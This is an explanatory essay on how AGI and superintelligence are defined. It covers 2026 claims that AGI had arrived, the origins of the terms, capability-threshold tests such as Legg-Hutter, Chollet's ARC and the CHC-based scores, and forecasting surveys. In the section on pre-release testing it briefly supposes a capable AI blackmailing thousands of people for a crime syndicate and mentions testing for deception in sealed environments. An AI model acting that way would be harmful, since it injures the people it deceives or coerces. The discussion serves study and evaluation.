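# Defining AGI and superintelligence: capability thresholds and their system-level and governance-based alternatives

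## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and what a definition has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning and calculating. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds people across virtually all of them. Beyond these broad definitions, researchers, companies and lawyers disagree about which people AI should be compared with, which tasks should count and how well it must perform, and some would rather not define the terms by performance at all. The disagreement had little practical importance until 2026, when prominent people in the industry began to announce that AGI, and then superintelligence, already existed.

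### The declarations of 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). He had been more direct before the announcement, saying in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). But Huang had already said the same in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, so it is hard to tell what he thought had changed by September.

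The AGI Society, a scholarly association with its own conference and journal, replied on 10 September. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would take success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Astra's results were relevant to several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had evaluated the model directly on the others. The society's underlying complaint was that the field has no generally accepted empirical test for AGI that Astra could pass or fail.

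When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That goes a little too far, since a loosely defined term can still describe a real aim, but by Brockman's own account the term no longer needed a test.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced it with Anthropic's model Claude. Two days later Elon Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," according to the headline of El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He named no model and offered no further evidence. The same day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the weaker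 claim that superintelligence "is arriving", as Lichtenberg reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026).

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed with Musk. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports his reply that nobody yet has a car that can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. Readers objected that 17-year-olds have 17 years of training first, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

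Others with equal authority to use the term still put AGI in the future. In October, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, estimated that it would arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who helped to coin the term, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reported in late November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 1 December that the company's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, but he did not claim that they would be AGI, according to the account of his remarks in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

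By the end of November, Musk held that superintelligence was here, while Legg put the chance that even AGI would not arrive by 2028 at more than one in three. Both had much the same public evidence. Some of the gap may be a disagreement about facts. Hassabis, for instance, thinks current systems fall short on continuous learning, dependable memory and consistency. But Huang could agree and still say that AGI has arrived, because nothing he has said makes those abilities a requirement for AGI.

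### Where the words come from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that such a machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave what became the standard definition, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Unlike Good, Bostrom doesn't specify which humans the intellect must exceed. Some later writers have used the best individual as the comparison, and others a large organisation.

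*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, traces the term "AGI" to two independent origins. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any phase of operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. In 2001 Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined the same phrase for a book by Ben Goertzel. In that book, Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin described AGI as a system with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", able to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve new ones. Unlike Gubrud's definition, theirs does not compare the system with people.

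Goertzel's circle used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" as a rallying cry. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel recalls to Musser that respectable AI research had retreated to narrow problems, and that anyone who talked of building thinking machines in the 1990s sounded like a crank. "General" described the range of a system's abilities, separately from how strong they were. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google still makes this distinction. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate. On that reading, AGI arrived with the language models, as he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023. He observes that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call ASI.

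Two of the term's pioneers disagree with him about Astra. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

### Five choices inside any definition

Most of these disputes are about five choices that anyone defining AGI or ASI must make, knowingly or not: what to judge, what to measure about it, whom to compare it with, what level to require, and who certifies the result.

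The thing being judged may be a model, an AI system or an arrangement. A *model* is the trained network alone. An *AI system* is a model together with its tools, its memory and the software that runs it, which engineers call a *harness*. The harness passes tasks to the model, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. An *arrangement* includes all the people, AI systems, rules and permissions involved in a piece of work. Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, so the name "Astra" alone does not identify what is being judged. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and because a bare model's results are a poor guide to how the deployed product performs. They admit that this awkwardly implies a model becomes more intelligent whenever someone builds it a better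 harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Mathematics offers harder cases. Within days of the AGI declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had generated it, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with what several achieved together. The Riemann proof raises the further question of whether to judge the AI alone or the whole arrangement of people and AI. Alpöge worked with Claude, and VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the results in that November's run of mathematical and scientific advances. Musk's superintelligence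 could be Claude, or it could be Alpöge and Claude together. Wang says that the remaining obstacles are no longer intelligence but know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Those obstacles lie within the arrangement, so whether they count against the claim depends on whether one is judging the arrangement or only the AI.

Musk and LeCun disagreed over what to measure, with one thinking of proofs and the other of cars and robots. Burnell and colleagues propose ten cognitive faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and score only what a system accomplishes, not how. They consider speed and what a system *tends* to do, as opposed to what it can do, important but leave them to separate tests. Bach's objection concerns how much reading and computing a system needs to produce an answer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work instead. A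 person can accept every number on Astra's scorecard and still reject the claim of AGI because they think the scorecard measures the wrong things.

The *reference group* is the group of people the machine is compared with. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, working under the same conditions and with the same tools as the AI. Other definitions use skilled workers or leading experts. Suppose a system that looks for hidden liabilities in contracts does better than 70 out of 100 adults from the general population but better than only 5 out of 100 practising contract lawyers. If the required level is "better than half the group", the system passes against the general population and fails against the lawyers, even though only the reference group has changed.

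Setting the level takes more than choosing a number, because today's systems have a *jagged profile*, performing far above people in some areas and below them in others. Averaging the areas would let brilliant mathematics make up for a poor memory, but Burnell and colleagues look at each faculty separately. A system above the median of the human sample on all ten faculties matches at least half of that sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches nearly everyone in it. Even then they would want further scrutiny, since no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability. Setting a level for superintelligence is harder still, because "far exceeds" has no obvious percentile and a scale that runs from the worst human to the best stops where ASI would begin.

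That leaves the question of who certifies that a system is AGI. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, and they want the test items kept private so that no system can have seen the answers in training. The Riemann proof shows what certification can look like. Its original version ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Inc. Russia reported that by 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished a series of independent technical checks, and that the proof had passed all the main ones. Mathematicians still had to digest the result, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised the problem as solved. There is no comparable process for AGI, and the people who said in September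 that it had arrived were the president of the company that sells Astra and the head of the company that sells the chips.

### What a definition is for

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, suggests in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* that anyone making the five choices should first ask what the definition is for, rather than search for the best definition. Its review covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Some terms describe the form such AI might take, while others describe the technical path towards it, its effects on society, or the particular capabilities that would make it dangerous.

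The review distinguishes three purposes a definition can serve. A *technological* definition helps people build AI by setting out a research community's subject, long-range goal and next steps. A *sociotechnical* definition helps people study AI's effects on the world, so it considers the technology together with the people who develop and maintain it. A *regulatory* definition specifies what a law applies to. The institute thinks definitions based on societal impact or capability usually serve regulators better than definitions based on technique.

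People use the terms AGI and ASI for four purposes: guiding research, forecasting, communication and triggering duties. Guiding research is the same as the technological purpose, and it hardly needs a threshold, because a profile of strengths and weaknesses is more useful to an engineer than a yes-or-no verdict. Forecasting needs a condition that two people who disagree about everything else would score in the same way. Otherwise, Legg's 65% and Hassabis's 2028 are not forecasts of the same event. In communication, a vague term can convey a warning or an ambition well enough if speaker and listener understand it in roughly the same way. Triggering duties tolerates the least vagueness. A *trigger* is a condition that, once met, brings a legal, contractual or safety duty into force, and somebody who stands to lose money or freedom of action will contest whether it has been met. Brockman's "spiritual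 concept" may be enough to rally a company, but no one could enforce a duty that depended on it.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes several problems with defining terms in law. A statute's definitions determine how far the law reaches and what an agency may do under it. Courts in many countries read terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not apply "advanced AI" as the experts who proposed the phrase understood it. A definition that works when it is drafted can also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, regulators had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. The institute calls this governance misspecification,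 because the legal term no longer matched the concern it was meant to represent.

Four competing kinds of definition are now used for these purposes. Under a *capability-threshold* definition, AGI or ASI exists once an AI's measured or judged performance passes a set level. A *system-level* definition applies to a group of AI agents, or to people and AI working under shared rules, and not to a single "AI system" as the name might suggest. Under an *effects-based* definition, the category applies once AI has changed the economy or society by a stated amount. A *governance-based* definition sets out who decides whether the category applies, by what procedure, and what duties or rights follow.

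## Definitions by cognitive performance

A capability-threshold definition needs a set of tasks, a way to score the AI on each one, a group of people to compare it with, a way to combine the comparisons, and a threshold the AI must meet. Few of the well-known definitions specify all five. When one is missing, whoever applies the definition has to supply it, so two people can reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

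### A score over every possible task

In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define machine intelligence without mentioning people at all. They proposed adding up an agent's performance over every task that a computer program could set it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

π stands for the agent, or more exactly for the rule it uses to pick each action from everything it has observed so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess against a fixed opponent, represented as a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Σ means adding the results for all computable environments, and Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the total.

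The term 2^(−K(μ)) sets how much each environment counts. If the shortest program for a guessing game were 10 bits long, the agent's reward there would get a weight of 1/1,024. A game that needed 20 bits would get a weight of about one in a million. An individual simple environment therefore counts far more than an individual complicated one. The weights also keep the total finite, even though there are infinitely many environments.

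Nobody can compute Υ. Confirming the value of K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program reproduces the environment, but some shorter programs run for a very long time without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will eventually finish. Finding a short program therefore gives an upper bound on K(μ) but doesn't show that nothing shorter exists. A researcher could estimate Υ from a sample of environments, but the estimate would depend on the sample and on the programming language used to measure the length of the environments' programs.

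The measure is still useful as background. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats it as a reason to think of intelligence as a continuum. At the far end is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which by definition gets the highest possible score but is incomputable, so real systems can only approach it from below. Because the scale is continuous, the report describes AGI and ASI informally and requires only that they lie far apart on it. That is reasonable for a report about what might come after AGI, but it means the report never uses the formula to judge an actual machine.

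Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the apparent neutrality of "universal intelligence". They argue that calling a behaviour intelligent is partly calling it desirable, so a definition implies a position on which behaviours are desirable even if it never discusses them. The formula for universal intelligence implies such a position because it counts every computable reward, including rewards for outcomes that no person would ever care about. Genewein and colleagues allow that one could restrict the sum to tasks of current and future human interest. But under a strict restriction, AIXI would lose many of its proofs of optimality, and someone would have to decide what people are interested in.

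### Learning as the thing to measure

In the Legg-Hutter measure, the agent enters each environment with no prior knowledge of it and has to learn how it works. Genewein and colleagues point out that the fair comparison with AIXI is therefore a model's architecture together with its training method. The trained language model is a less suitable comparison because it has already done most of its learning.

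In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the new tasks depart from that experience. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough practice data or by building in the answers. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. If neither began with more relevant knowledge, Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, even though both would score the same on a test of playing strength.

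His puzzles are meant to apply this idea. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules are meant to be unfamiliar to everyone, so that knowledge from books helps little. ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score depended so heavily on its harness, is a later, interactive benchmark in the same series.

Outsiders can measure a commercial model's skill, but they can only guess at its efficiency, the ratio of skill to experience, because they seldom know what data it was trained on. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also worry that a prominent benchmark leads researchers to pursue high scores, whatever its designer intended. Most later definitions adopt Chollet's idea that an AGI must be able to learn new things, but leave out how much data it needs to do so.

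### Percentiles, and a separate scale for autonomy

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

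Morris and colleagues would choose the people an AI is compared with according to the task. For example, they would compare its English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system gets the highest level that it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. In September 2023 they judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated them "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

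A system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but it does not have to do physical work. Morris and colleagues did not list the other tasks or say what share of them counts as "most", except that it would probably be very high but below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. They proposed a procedure instead. To show that a system is not AGI at some level, a critic needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A system reaches the level by passing most of a large test, to which testers keep adding tasks until the failures still undiscovered are too odd to matter in practice. Someone would have to build that test before applying the grid to Astra.

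The grid classifies systems as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces these two categories with a graded scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, the scale has five steps, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how diverse they are. This seems a clear improvement, because it matters to an employer whether a system handles six office tasks or six hundred, and the six-task system fits neither of the grid's categories well.

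Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance. Their scale has six levels: no AI, AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, and a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. In their example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners, examiners and people who enjoy driving may still need cars that don't. Two hospitals could therefore run the same Expert AGI at different levels of autonomy, one as a consultant that answers when a doctor asks and the other as an agent that acts alone. The risks to patients would differ even though the system's AGI level was the same.

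OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This combines autonomy with performance, which Morris and colleagues treat separately. An AI that could do nearly every paid job, but whose owners only let it make suggestions, would count as AGI on their grid. Whether it would count under the charter depends on whether "highly autonomous" describes what the system can do or what people let it do.

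Morris and colleagues approve of the charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it works inside, and they see economic value as a possible yardstick. But they object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined price, and that a system can't create value until it is in use, which law or public opinion might prevent even if the system is capable. They put the charter's threshold at about the Virtuoso level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reject economic value as a research goal because it reduces scientific and social questions to one financial measure.

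The charter also does not specify whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages. An AI that excelled at desk work but could not do physical work might meet the threshold measured by wages but not by jobs. The charter does not specify which humans the system must outperform, either. These gaps do little harm in a mission statement, but anyone who wanted to test Astra against the charter would have to resolve them first.

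### Ten abilities from human intelligence testing

Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks for others to write. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and its proficiency in each. To make this testable, the paper bases its tasks on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that the designers of most major intelligence tests have drawn on since about 2000. Psychologists built the theory using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests together when people who do well on one tend to do well on the others.

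One standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and physical coordination. According to an appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues set aside six physical or sensory abilities and derived ten domains for machines from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
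|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The points are awarded for narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has ten points, with four for induction (discovering the rule behind some examples), two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. A grader can test adaptation with a card-sorting game in which the player hears only "right" or "wrong" and must work out the unstated rule. GPT-5 missed the adaptation point and earned two of the four for induction. To test memory storage, a grader might introduce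 somebody and ask for her name the next day. Neither model earned any points for tasks of that kind.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, relied on the original table. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in October 2025 that no system was likely to score 100 within a year. No score has been published for Astra or the latest Claude, so it is hard to say how close any system came.

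The zero for storing memories matters a lot to the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness elsewhere. A model that learns nothing from yesterday's conversation can appear to remember it if the software pastes the whole transcript back into its working memory. They consider this inefficient and think it will fail on jobs that build up context over weeks. An engineer might reply that the method doesn't matter if the job gets done. That depends on whether the test is meant to predict useful work or to find out which human abilities a machine has. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that theirs is meant to do the latter, and they do not offer their score as a forecast of automation.

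*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that borrowing from psychology has an advantage, because a company with a model to sell cannot rewrite the theory of human abilities to suit it. But many choices remain open, such as how to adapt tests for machines, how to weight the domains, what memory aids to allow and how to combine the results. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are one option among several. They supply example tasks and let each grader judge whether a system can do them, so two honest graders may reach different totals.

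The ten abilities come from factor analysis of *human* test scores. A person who can recite a long list of numbers backwards probably has other mental strengths too, but a machine that can do this may not. Morris and colleagues had already warned that researchers need to check whether psychological tests measure the same thing in a computer before relying on them.

"Well-educated adult" is also a demanding standard. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 points represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, which is not the same as having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points on musical judgement or calculus. The standard describes an idealised person, and the test does not measure how many real people would meet it.

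### Google DeepMind's human sample

In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues try to fill this last gap. They say that earlier efforts, including the ten-ability test, lack robust comparisons with people and don't cover the full breadth of human cognition. Their framework lists ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic eight.

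The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the AI a broad set of tasks for each faculty, varied enough in format and difficulty that a quirk of one test cannot decide the result. They then give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages as a profile. Burnell and colleagues want error bars at every stage, since the same model can give very different answers to the same question on different runs.

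Burnell and colleagues attach no official AGI threshold to the profile. They expect a system that scores below the median on even one faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks that most people manage. They also considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but a single top performer's score is too unstable a benchmark. Much of the test does not exist yet. Good private tests are scarce, and they find large gaps for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Demis Hassabis thinks current systems fall short in learning and memory, so the shortage of learning tests weakens the framework in an area where its results would be most interesting.

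Legg, Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe worked on both this framework and the 2023 levels, but the two use different reference groups. The 2023 levels use adults who have the relevant skill, while the 2026 framework uses a cross-section of adults with a secondary education. The difference matters little for everyday reading, but most of the cross-section can't write software. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as "median human-level on most 'cognitive' tasks" and equate this with the "Competent" level, although that level refers to the median *skilled* adult. The three documents, all from one company and with Legg and Dafoe in common, thus leave it unclear whether an AGI has to code as well as an average programmer or as well as an average person.

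### One profile, several verdicts

People most often overlook how to combine the scores. Suppose a laboratory tests a system on ten abilities, each scored out of 100, and gives the same tests to a large sample of adults.

| Ability | System's score | Median adult's score | Share of adults outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 98 | 60 | 99% |
| Reading and writing | 96 | 75 | 95% |
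| Mathematics | 99 | 45 | 99% |
| Reasoning | 88 | 60 | 92% |
| Working memory | 90 | 55 | 97% |
| Long-term learning | 15 | 70 | 1% |
| Recall of facts | 84 | 65 | 85% |
| Vision | 72 | 85 | 15% |
| Hearing | 83 | 80 | 58% |
| Speed | 95 | 50 | 99% |

The ten scores add up to 820, an average of 82. Someone who defines AGI as a total of 100%, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, would say that the system is most of the way to AGI.

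If the system is judged by its lowest score, only the 15 for long-term learning counts. If the pass mark is 50 on every ability, the system falls far short, and further progress in mathematics can't help it. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a scheme of this strict kind. An agent's score within each family of abilities, such as memory or social interaction, is its worst result on any set of tests, and the agent has to clear a separate threshold in every family to reach a given level.

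A percentile rule can produce a third result. The system beats the median adult on eight abilities out of ten. If AGI means reaching the median on most abilities, the system is AGI when "most" means at least eight in ten, but not when it means at least nine in ten.

Now suppose the developers raise the system's long-term learning score from 15 to 55. The average rises slightly, to 86. The lowest score is now 55, so the strict judge's answer changes from no to yes. The percentile count stays at eight because the median adult scores 70 on long-term learning. A judge who requires the median on all ten abilities would still fail the system, both for long-term learning and for vision, where it scores 72 and the median adult scores 85.

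GPT-5's actual profile had the same shape, with a total of 57 and a lowest score of 0. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points overall and none for storing memories would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine that is held back by its weakest part. If the comparison is right, a measure closer to the lowest score would fit their theory better than the sum of the ten scores. The total is still useful for tracking progress between models, which may be why the figures of 27 and 57 became the best-known part of the paper.

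### How far above people is superintelligence?

Hendrycks and colleagues use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, under which an AI must "greatly" exceed humans at nearly every kind of thinking that matters. This conveys the idea, but a tester would still need to know how large a margin counts as "greatly" and which humans to compare the AI with.

Morris and colleagues define ASI as a system that outperforms every individual human at a wide range of tasks. The protein-folding program AlphaFold already does so at one task. ASI might also do things that no person can, such as interpreting brain signals or communicating with animals.

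Genewein and colleagues set a much higher threshold. They require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. With 20,000 experts, that comes to 200,000 years of skilled work. The ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

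One ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so it would be odd to compare it with a single person. Genewein and colleagues instead compare it with a group as large as a whole research field or a big corporation, so they don't have to decide where one AI ends and a collective begins.

The definition uses a fixed date because people become more capable as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools. Without a cutoff, a group of humans could match an ASI at anything by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer, so nothing would ever count as superhuman. Limiting the group to 2010 technology rules this out, as long as one accepts the report's judgement that even tens of thousands of experts could not have built an ASI from that starting point in ten years.

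Genewein and colleagues considered another test, "human obsolescence", which compares the AI working alone with the same AI working alongside a large group of people. If the two do virtually equally well, the people contribute nothing and the AI is an ASI. They rejected this test for two reasons. First, it could set the bar far higher still, since people who use AI well might go on adding something long after the AI had overtaken every unaided organisation. Second, the name is misleading. People would not be obsolete even if they could no longer improve the AI's thinking, because someone would still have to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile. The first reason is stronger, because a better name would resolve the second.

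Their chosen bar is hard to apply in practice because nobody can assemble the experts or send them back to 2010. A tester would have to estimate what such a group could have done, probably from the record of real research fields. The Riemann Hypothesis is about as favourable a case as one could find. Mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859, so the November proof plausibly meets the bar on that problem, if one ignores Levent Alpöge's part in it. For Musk's announcement to be correct, the same would have to be true in virtually every other domain.

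The terms overlap in the wide gap between the performance of the median person and that of the research field. Genewein and colleagues place a system that performs at expert level on all tasks, but no higher, between AGI and ASI. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, notes that people differ too much for there to be one "human level", so it defines several levels. "Human-competitive" AI performs tasks at an average level, "expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks as experts do, and "full" AGI performs essentially all tasks at or above the level of top experts. Superintelligence surpasses even the pooled expertise of humans. No human would qualify as full AGI under these definitions, whereas roughly half of humanity would meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for AGI on any given task.

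### Testing before anyone depends on it

The best reason to define AGI by performance, even though this leaves so much to the judge, is that a laboratory can test ability before it releases the AI, and the result does not depend on who will use it. Morris and colleagues make this one of their six principles. They distinguish an AI that could replace a certain share of workers from one that has replaced them. A test is enough to establish that an AI could replace them, without society having to go through the replacement, and a legal ban or a cautious employer does not change the result.

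The advantage of defining AGI by cognitive performance is greatest for dangerous abilities, because a definition based on effects in the world could only record the harm after it had happened. Morris and colleagues lean towards including skills such as deception and advanced biochemistry in an AGI test, provided testers keep the system in a sealed environment. They concede that a public test of this sort might show malicious people what to aim for.

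For a related reason, it matters that the definition does not depend on who uses the system. *Keep the Future Human* describes a hypothetical full AGI running the diagnoses, clinical trials and staff rota of a research hospital, and another blackmailing thousands of people for a crime syndicate. The ability is the same in both cases. Someone deciding whether to release the system wants to know about that ability, and cannot know in advance who the customers will be.

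In practice, the independence is imperfect. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it produced better pictures than most people can draw. But they thought it was only "Competent" for many users, because getting the best results required so much skill with prompts that people had begun selling them. Testers therefore have to decide whose prompts to use. They also have to make sure that the system has not seen the questions before, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to see whether the score drops. Burnell and colleagues add that anyone who plans to use an AI for a particular job should still test it on that job from beginning to end. A profile of ten faculties may help explain why the system fails at the job, but researchers have not yet shown how well such a profile predicts failure.

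## What a capability threshold does for forecasting and communication

Forecasters used capability thresholds long before any laboratory had a system worth testing against one. A threshold gives them a definite event to predict. For example, one forecaster might give even odds that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2040. Another can put a different date on the same event, and both can later see who was closer. A prediction that a lot will change once AI is good enough can't be proved wrong, because it includes no date or definite event.

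### A common event to date

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has asked researchers about much the same event since 2016. The first round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), went to 1,634 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to ignore any advantage that comes purely from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and adds, "Think feasibility, not adoption." A supermarket that could replace its cashiers but kept them because customers liked them would not delay HLMI.

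The surveys combine respondents' answers into one date by averaging their probabilities and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. The 2016 survey gave 2061. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have hardly changed between rounds, so a different date reflects different opinions or respondents rather than a new definition. The 2022 round gave a date of about 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a date of 2047 from the 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. AI Impacts carried out a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. That round gave 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey.

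Asking researchers when they expected "AGI" could not have shown this, because the meaning of the word might have changed as much as their expectations. The figures still warrant some caution. For the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The surveyors think the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the conferences and journals it sampled. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, so the respondents had not seen GPT-5, let alone Astra.

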